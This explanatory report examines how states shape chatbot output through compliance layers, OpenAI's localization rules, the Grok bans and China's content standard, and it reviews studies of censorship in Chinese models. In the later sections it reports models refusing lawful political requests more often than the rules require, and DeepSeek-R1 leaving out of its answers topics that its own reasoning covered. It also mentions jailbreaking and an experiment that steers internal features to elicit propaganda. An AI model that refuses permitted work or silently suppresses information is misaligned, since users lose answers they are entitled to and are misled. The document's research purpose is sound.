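Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers political or commercial answers this way, and the example of a state that requires certain framings on selected topics is hypothetical. But the technique is practical at scale. Watermarking systems such as SynthID-Text already adjust word choice so that software can later recognize generated text, without visibly reducing its quality.

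The proposed remedy is to run the service on secure hardware that signs a record of the exact model, steering rules and settings in use. An auditor could then confirm that the operator used the rules it disclosed. The operator would have to agree to this or be required to by law, and someone would still have to judge whether the rules were acceptable.

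## Country rules as layers around a global model

A company that runs one model worldwide can follow a country's rules without building a national variant by putting a compliance layer around the model. The layer applies different prompts and filters to a question from Jakarta than to the same question from Lisbon. This is probably the most common way that a government's rules affect the answers its people get from foreign chatbots.

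### One request through the layer

Suppose a country bans the promotion of homosexuality, and a student there asks a foreign chatbot for the main arguments for same-sex marriage. The service first has to work out which country's rules apply. It can use the student's internet address, the country on the account, the payment card or, if a university bought the service, the contract, but these can indicate different countries. A student who uses a VPN, which sends her traffic through another country, may appear to be in Sweden, while a Swede on holiday gets the local restrictions. The company could reduce such errors by collecting more location data, but a record of who asked about gay rights, and from where, could endanger the people in it.

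Next, the service selects a policy. Few statutes are precise enough for software to apply, so someone at the company, probably a lawyer, has to turn the law into instructions. Here the lawyer must decide whether a list of arguments promotes homosexuality or only informs people about a debate. If the company risks a fine for letting something through and loses little by blocking too much, it will tend to read the ban broadly. The policy can also become outdated, for example if a court narrows the law and nobody edits the instructions.

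The service then applies the policy with a prompt, a filter or a tuned variant of the model.

| Method | How the rule takes effect | What often goes wrong | Whether the service can tell what it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model reads the rule before the question | Users talk the model out of the rule, or its effect fades in a long conversation | Only if the model reports it accurately |
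| Filter | A separate program checks the question or the answer and blocks some of them | The program misses banned text and blocks innocent text | Yes, the program has the text and the rule |
| Tuned variant | Further training changes how the model answers | The change spreads to related subjects and takes more training to undo | Mostly not, because the model never wrote the missing text |

In the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) points out that AI models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can bypass their restrictions (jailbreak them). The student might therefore get the full list of arguments by asking again or rewording the question.

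Finally, the service should tell the student what it withheld. This is easiest with a filter, because a tuned variant may produce a bland paragraph about the history of marriage, with no deleted passage for a notice to describe. A company that promises accurate notices therefore has a good reason to use filters, even though they are cruder. The notice should also say why the material was withheld. If the chatbot only replies that it can't help, the student cannot tell whether the cause was the law, the company's own safety rules or a fault.

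### Changing a rule by editing its text

A filter built on an ordinary classifier learns one definition of hate speech from a large set of labelled examples, so changing the definition requires new labels and more training. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that reads a written policy together with the text it judges, then outputs a 1 or 0 to show whether the text falls under the policy. The developers built it to label posts on online platforms, but an operator could use the same kind of model to check users' questions to a chatbot and its answers.

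An operator changes the rule by editing the policy. Suppose a policy bans calls for violence against five listed religious groups. If one country's law also protects the royal family, the operator adds them to that country's copy of the list, and the model applies the new rule to the next message. An operator elsewhere could delete one of the religious groups just as quickly.

This works only if the model follows the policy rather than its own general sense of what hate speech looks like. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on contradictory examples, in which the same message breaks one policy and is acceptable under another, so a model that ignored the policy text could not get all the labels right. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as harassment and drug sales, and four variations on each, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they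 also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group.

The policies had to be clear for this to work. To find unclear wording, the team had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each policy. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. Where the labels differed, the team reviewed the texts by hand and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two versions gave nearly the same results.

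Chakrabarti and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the model flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They tested the model on texts and policy variations kept out of training. The table compares it with GPT-4o. Ethos is a hate-speech test from outside the project.

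| Subject | CoPE precision (%) | CoPE recall (%) | CoPE F1 (%) | GPT-4o F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| Incivility | 93 | 87 | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 30 |

At the test-set rates, for every 1,000 harassing messages the filter would catch 780, miss 220 and wrongly flag about 350 innocent ones. For every 1,000 hate speech messages, it would catch 930 and wrongly flag about 115 innocent ones. Banned messages are probably rarer in a live service than in the test set, so a larger share of the flagged messages would be innocent. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it caught only 17 percent of the cases. It is a 2024 model, and newer general models may do better.

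CoPE has 9 billion parameters and takes less than a fifth of a second to judge a text on one Nvidia A100 chip, so a service could feasibly check every message. But the evidence does not yet support using it for country rules in general. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it only on American English, although the underlying model handles other languages. They also left out policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Laws against false news, insult and incitement often depend on those judgments. Before an operator can use such a filter to enforce a ban on "undermining national unity", someone has to decide which sentences the ban covers.

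One advantage of the written policy over a tuned model is that outsiders can read it if the operator publishes it. The training doesn't depend on whether the policy is good. Chakrabarti and colleagues say the method requires clear answers but doesn't require them to be wise.

### OpenAI's rules for localization

OpenAI set out its approach to country versions on 6 February 2026. In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models, and that the rest need to adapt the best available one to their languages, laws and cultural norms. It takes the limits on such adaptation from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, ranks instructions by five levels of authority:

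1. Root rules are fixed, and no message in a conversation can override them.
2. System rules come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user, such as teenagers.
3. Developer instructions come from the company or institution that builds a service on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are weak defaults that a hint is enough to change. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly asked for swearing.

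OpenAI puts some of its rules at the lower levels so that others can change them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults. Users can override these with an explicit instruction, and so can developers, who rank above users. A government that builds a service on an OpenAI model would have a developer's authority.

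Above this ranking, OpenAI sets "red lines" that apply to every deployment, including those under its OpenAI for Countries programme. It commits to prohibiting the use of its models for severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. The last red line commits OpenAI to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

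OpenAI makes further promises for products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

- People will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- Localization will not override the Spec's binding rules. It may change language or tone, but not the "substance or balance of facts presented".
- If OpenAI omits something because of a legal requirement, the response will include a notice giving the type of information and the reason, though not the content itself. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

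In March it described a related promise never to use system messages in such products to compromise objectivity on purpose.

In the Spec, OpenAI says that localization should never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement leaves this exception out of the second promise. OpenAI needs the exception to operate in countries that restrict speech, because removing a fact changes the balance of an answer. But where a law demands an omission, the user's main protection is the notice. The student who asked about same-sex marriage would learn that something had been left out because of the law and what sort of thing it was, and she could then look elsewhere.

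A notice about omissions and additions does not work well for slanted wording. The chatbot from the previous section calls a new regulation a safeguard more often than a burden, but its operator has not removed or added any facts. The promise about the balance of facts should rule out such a slant in ChatGPT. If a law required the slant, though, the exception would apply, and there might be no particular sentence to mark.

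As worded, the exception covers any law, from an ordinary rule on defamation to a ban on criticizing the ruler. The red lines still apply, so OpenAI should refuse a legal order to help persecute a minority. A ban on information about gay rights is harder to classify, because OpenAI could treat enforcing it as either legal compliance or scaled exclusion. Human-rights law has tests for such cases, but the exception does not include them.

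OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since October 2025. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision, on 29 October 2026, as a reorganization around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found the red lines unchanged. The promises for consumer products and the legal exception were under the same heading as the red lines in 2025, so they presumably remain too.

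According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm when it explains what root rules are for, and more on exposing private information or "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, though most key elements appear in both versions. For a service in Vietnam or the Emirates, the applicable laws would include local ones, so the new wording may make local restrictions a little easier to justify.

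The Spec describes what OpenAI intends, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it, because training lags behind new rules, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. OpenAI adds that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec therefore does not show which filters run in which country. With the March article, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. Researchers could adapt these, put the same questions to ChatGPT from several countries and look for differences that no notice explains.

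### The Estonian and Emirati versions

OpenAI names one example of localization, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that it was piloting in February 2026. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for educational institutions, and incorporates Estonian curricula and teaching methods. On the day OpenAI published its statement, Albergotti reported that the company was also working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

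People familiar with the project told Albergotti that the Emirati version would take account of the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was designing it for government use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One unnamed person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still open at the time, and this account is not evidence that OpenAI had agreed.

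The two versions are probably similar technically. OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because that would cost too much, and Albergotti reports that it uses post-training instead. A curriculum is political too. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country, which contradicts Russian officials' account. But a curriculum is public, so parents and teachers can read and dispute it. A ruling family's preferred political line may not be written down, so outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the chatbot had gone beyond it.

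OpenAI also has more reason to please its Emirati client than to please an ordinary customer. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. When Albergotti wrote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion from investors.

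The red lines cover both versions. The further promises, about safety information, factual balance and notices, cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A chatbot for civil servants is not one of these, and by the plain wording neither is a product that schools obtain for their students. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models and administrators of an organization's ChatGPT subscription to follow the same principles but does not require them to, subject to its separate usage policies. It may well apply the principles in Estonia anyway, but the strongest protections do not clearly bind OpenAI in either of the two localized versions it is known to have worked on.

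OpenAI gives two reasons for being less strict with developers and organizations, and both are weaker when the client is a government. It expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose business in an open market, but a civil servant cannot easily switch to a competitor when her ministry has chosen the chatbot. OpenAI also says that anyone can turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This partly holds in the UAE, where Albergotti reports that the global ChatGPT will remain available. There OpenAI plans to adapt answers where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applies. An official could then ask both chatbots the same question and compare the answers, if the government allows access to both.

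Whether the red lines would stop a pro-monarchy slant depends on how OpenAI interprets them. One root rule in the 2025 Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups. It allows persuasive political content for a broad audience, such as a speech supporting a candidate, unless the content exploits a particular group's characteristics. A chatbot that gives every user the same favourable account of the government would probably comply with this rule. The red line against manipulation is broader and could cover a steady slant that users do not know about. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, but a government could deny that describing its own record is either.

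### What states ask for

The UAE's request is one of several kinds of demands that governments make of AI companies. Some governments ban certain content, some want a particular framing, some require disclosure, and some set conditions for what they will buy. These demands require different parts of a compliance layer and differ in how much they change what a user can learn.

Bans on content are the most familiar kind of country rule. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some answers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after the chatbot produced insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A filter suits this kind of order fairly well, although whether something is an insult depends on context. Users lose some content, but the provider can at least notify them.

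A required framing goes further, because the state decides how the chatbot should describe something as well as what it must leave out. Russia and Belarus have announced a plan for AI built on "traditional values", but it concerns their own AI and places no duty on a company such as OpenAI. The UAE's reported hope is therefore the closer example for a global model. China's rules, which combine banned content with required values, are the most developed case. A filter cannot impose a framing alone, because it can only block or pass what the model writes. The company needs a prompt or a tuned variant, and these methods leave the least that it could report in a notice.

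Disclosure rules don't change the substance of an answer. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It requires providers to ensure people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated audio, images and video. A company can meet these duties with a label. The law also bans using AI for fabricated content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which a company would find much harder to turn into a clear policy. Most national laws will probably combine different kinds of requirements.

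Governments can also act as customers. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, directs American agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts and test results, without handing over the model's parameters. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays to remove the system.

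These buying conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and private users can still choose any model. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so a cautious vendor has a reason to move its model away from one side's ideas. A company that doesn't want to maintain a separate federal version might make the same change for everyone. The visibility requirement is still worth having. Under such a clause, the operator of the Emirati government's chatbot could adopt the monarchy's line only where users had asked for it or could easily see that it was there.

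### The Grok bans

A government can change a foreign model without having one of its own. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to make sexualized images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week.

On 14 January X announced that Grok on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, a change that applied to all users worldwide. It also said that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. This second measure was a compliance layer, and it has the weaknesses described above, beginning with the need to establish where the user is. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the companies added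 or promised safeguards. Indonesia did so conditionally and kept the option of another ban.

The bans were probably not the only cause, since regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were pressing the companies at the same time, and suppliers usually give more weight to wealthy markets. The demand was also unusually easy to agree on, because hardly anyone defends sexual images of children or of women who have not consented. It concerned one feature that engineers could switch off. Indonesia could not use a three-week ban to get a chatbot that reasons about family duties as most Indonesians do. A government that wants such a chatbot still has to find someone to build or tune the model. For limits that nearly all countries share, though, blocking a service costs far less than building one, and in this case it got results within weeks.

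### Other developers

Google has sometimes chosen to have its chatbot avoid a subject. In February 2024, Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist, and an Indian minister said that the answer broke Indian law. The following month, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering many questions about elections in India, and it applied similar restrictions in other countries holding elections that year. Google described this as a precaution ahead of the votes. Such a policy treats every party alike, and Google does not have to decide which answers are fair, but voters lose a source of ordinary information, such as how to register.

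Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in some countries, including China and Russia. In September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from excluded countries. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules for how its models act with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. Explicit rules are probably easier to adapt to one country's law, since a company can add an exception to a rule and publish it, while it is much less clear what a local exception to good character would look like.

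Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not grant companies based in the European Union the right to use the models that handle images as well as text. A licence is almost the only country rule that the developer of an open-weight model can set, because the model runs on other people's machines, where the developer cannot add a filter. Whoever builds a service on the model has to add the compliance layer, as the Latam-GPT team also expects of its users.

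People can also run an open model without any layer. Albergotti expects governments to have more trouble controlling AI than they had with social media, partly because some open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, and dissidents could share versions that question the government. Those versions would be less capable than the largest models, and most people will probably keep using whatever their phone, school or employer provides. A country's rules for the large services would therefore still determine what most of its people read, even if a motivated minority could avoid them.

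## How China's content rules are built into models and services

China has the most developed system of state-mandated values, which a government sets and backs with law, licensing or purchasing power. The Chinese government leaves the engineering to companies, but it holds them responsible for what their chatbots write and monitors them, as it has long done with social media. Some of the rules also affect people outside China, because many of them now use the same models.

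The basic legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the official list that Wu and colleagues expanded into their corpus of rules. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening to the public. Violations carry penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

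A ban on "harming the nation's image" could cover a wide range of speech, from reporting on a famine to mocking the national football team. A national standard now lists risks and sets some numerical targets, but companies are largely left to decide what the ban covers.

### The national standard

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports that providers have to meet the standard's test requirements to get approval for public release. Some of the companies it applies to helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

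CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists 31 risks in five categories. It also gives the minimum number of keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
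| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information | No minimum | 20 |

Most of these risks would fit a safety policy in almost any country. The only openly political ones are three of the eight in the first category, which cover threats to the state: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and promoting separatism or undermining stability. Another three cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography. The last two are "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits. Both can become political,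 depending on who decides what is false or illegal.

Putting all eight under one heading makes the political rules look like ordinary safety rules. If a company reports a good score for "core socialist values", an outsider can't tell how its model treats criticism of the government as opposed to pornography.

The requirements start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, a company has to sample it and skip it if more than 5 percent of the content falls under any of the first 29 risks. The rule excludes the whole source, so if the company judged that 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed the national image, it would have to leave out the sports pages too. The company then filters what it collects. It may use foreign data if it combines them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. These steps don't remove the state media that Waight and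 colleagues found in Chinese web text, so the filtering probably further increases the share of text that gives the official view.

The standard also covers the people who label examples for post-training. They must complete training in the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and a second person must approve every safety label. These labellers apply rules that someone else has set, unlike the raters in ordinary preference training.

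The company also compiles at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and several banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions. Another has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it must not refuse.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of banned content |
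| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of banned content |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model must not refuse include ones about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't comply by making its model avoid Chinese politics altogether. The model's answers also must not harm the national image. Together, these two rules come close to requiring a favourable account of the political system, although the standard contains no sample answers.

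CEIAS believes that companies write their own questions to check for unnecessary refusals. A company could choose easy ones about the political system and pass, even if its model refuses many other harmless questions. The refusal rates also appear in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90 percent requirement is in the main text, so the refusal rates may bind companies less strictly.

The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company has to train the model itself to comply and can't rely on a filter alone. But a model could pass this test and still produce banned content in one of every ten answers. The standard therefore also requires services to monitor what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter banned content. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword filter and must keep safety logs that the company or user can upload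 or export.

Many of the other requirements are not political. For example, companies must get people's consent before training on their personal information, and users must be able to stop a service from training on their conversations, ideally in no more than four clicks. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

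### Registration and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies added 133 of them in September and October. Another 955 apps and functions had registered with local offices because they use a model that already has a national filing. Each product must display the name and number of the model it uses. CEIAS gives totals of 611 services and 306 apps for November 2025, so the number of filed services doubled in about a year. Many of these services probably share the same few base models.

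The regulator can fine a company or shut its service down. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues write in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) that authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. From April to July 2025, the regulator also ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. In a progress report that Pan and Xu quote, it praised BaiChuan for dropping questionable data sources and the security company 360 for getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

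### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues studied how five popular services block answers. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they chose 80 potentially sensitive questions and wrote each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they submitted all 240 versions to each service's website five times, with web search switched on. They also recorded the data passing between their browser and the service, which showed the stage at which each block occurred.

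The services blocked some questions as soon as they arrived, and four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" this way. They blocked others during or after the web search, before the model had written anything. They blocked the rest while the answer was appearing, so a user could see part of it before it vanished. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, and then the service replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

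The table shows how many versions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs. The last column gives the most common blocking stage and its share of the service's blocks.

| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
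| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. At the output stage, they blocked only 29 of 349 affected questions in every run. Input filters check the same words each time, whereas the model's answers, which output filters check, can vary.

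Doubao's low total includes only blocks from outside the model. A service needs fewer of these if its model has learned to refuse or to repeat the official position, so the low total doesn't mean that Doubao answers freely.

Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone is too unreliable for rules this strict. Developers cannot remove every objectionable passage from so much training text, and even a model trained on clean text can invent something illegal. Its answers also vary by chance, and users can persuade it to ignore its training. The researchers did not test the models with the filters off, so they could not measure how often training fails. But all five companies pay for filters and risk annoying users with answers that disappear, which suggests that they don't trust training alone either.

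Web search makes it harder for companies to comply with the content rules. Seven of the 33 websites that the services cited most often are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. A Chinese chatbot can therefore retrieve pages that most of its Chinese users cannot open, and the company has to rely on the model or a filter to keep material from those pages out of the answer.

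The services applied these blocks outside mainland China, where all the tests took place. Smaller trials in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same kinds of blocking. These companies applied Chinese restrictions to people in Taipei, whereas OpenAI plans to apply a country's restrictions in that country. The services also told users little about why they were blocked. Baidu's service suggested talking about something else, Doubao apologized that it could not answer, and none of the messages that Ablove and colleagues quote mentions a law.

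### Refusals and errors from the models

Pan and Xu tested the models through the companies' APIs instead of the public websites. They assembled 145 questions on Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to nine models, in 100 separate conversations for most models. Four were Chinese, and the other five were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2.

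When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The other models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek did this about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the GPT range at about 8 percent, though BaiChuan had refused most of the questions. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, such as one that said no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. One model avoided a question about internet censorship by writing that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the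 imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary hallucination, since models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data.

Censored training data could also contribute to the refusals, since Chinese models learn from Chinese text from which censors have already removed a great deal, but it does not appear to be the main cause. If it were, the language of the question should matter more than where the developer is based. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. A Chinese model asked in English still refused far more often than an American model asked in Chinese.

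If weaker technology or different customers explained the gap, the Chinese models should also do badly on harmless questions. Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive questions from the 145, checking that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on them. On these, the Chinese models' refusal rates were much closer to those of the other models. The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the gap, because ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might explain its openness equally well.

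Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important factor but do not claim to have proved it. Their test also missed behavior that only users of the public services see, such as the deletion of a whole conversation. Some refusals had no obvious connection to politics. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

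Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice when an answer leaves out the subject they asked about. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such answers. They asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles, then compared its answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Only 12 topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning included the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. None of 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage, had either problem.

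Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared that model's answers with R1's. R1's answers less often contained words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "participation". This is weaker evidence, because two models can choose different words for many reasons and the second model may have been censored too. The keyword test is also crude, since an answer can discuss a subject without naming it or name it without saying anything useful. But counting only refusals would have found 12 problems and missed the other 72.

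### Newer models

The restrictions have persisted in newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, the four models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about the invented place. Kimi provided a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was set in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

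The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to mobilize others, compared with 33 percent of requests that only stated a view. Even when requests supported the government, the models refused 54 percent of those to organize people and 24 percent of those to express support. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize.

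The models were stricter than those censors in one respect, because they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. This is arguably stricter than the national standard too, under which a model should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit banned content. The models could usually tell criticism from organizing. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four labelled plain criticism correctly 95 percent of the time. Developers may be making models refuse more than the rules require because a banned answer could hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal, although Liu and colleagues could not confirm this.

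American models also refused more requests about China (23 percent) than about the foreign country (none). In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found no statistically reliable evidence that Chinese models as a group were especially likely to refuse political requests compared with other harmful ones. That result depended heavily on which American models they included, so the comparisons within each model are better evidence than any overall ranking of countries.

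CEIAS found that the effect extends to questions about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, on subjects from cuisine to press freedom. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese positions displaced much or all of the expected answer 24 percent of the time in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. Answers about food and geography were unaffected, except those about Taiwan. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by calling the island an inalienable part of China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes three other European assessments, including one by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, that also found content controls reaching beyond China's domestic politics.

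The CEIAS results come from single runs that Claude scored, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between languages varies widely by model. GLM-5 went from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Mandarin, while Qwen stayed at about 14 percent in both. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu's finding that origin matters more than language therefore doesn't hold for every newer model.

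Language can also change how a model refuses. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 percent of their answers in Chinese and 2 percent of those in English. Counting only outright refusals would make the answers in Chinese look more open than they were.

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a difference in the opposite direction on questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko attributes the gap to deliberate propaganda for foreign readers, but the evidence for that is thin. Two other Chinese models also did worse in English, but by only one question each. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty.

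### What reaches products built abroad

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models around the world. A foreign company that builds on one of these models may inherit some of its political restrictions, depending on how the company accesses it.

| How a foreign company uses the model | Restrictions trained into the model | The Chinese provider's filters |
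|---|---|---|
| Through the provider's own service | Yes | Yes, though they may differ from those on its website |
| By running the published parameters | Yes, unless someone retrains them | No |
| By training a different model on its answers | Sometimes | No |

Some of the censorship is in the models' parameters. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when the model ran on the researchers' own machines, where the company's filters did not apply. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found patterns in the internal state of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, that corresponded to particular pro-China narratives. When the researchers strengthened these patterns and asked "What's on your mind?", the model wrote Communist Party talking points instead of its usual neutral reply. Even without this steering, it declined to explain the significance of 4 June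 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre.

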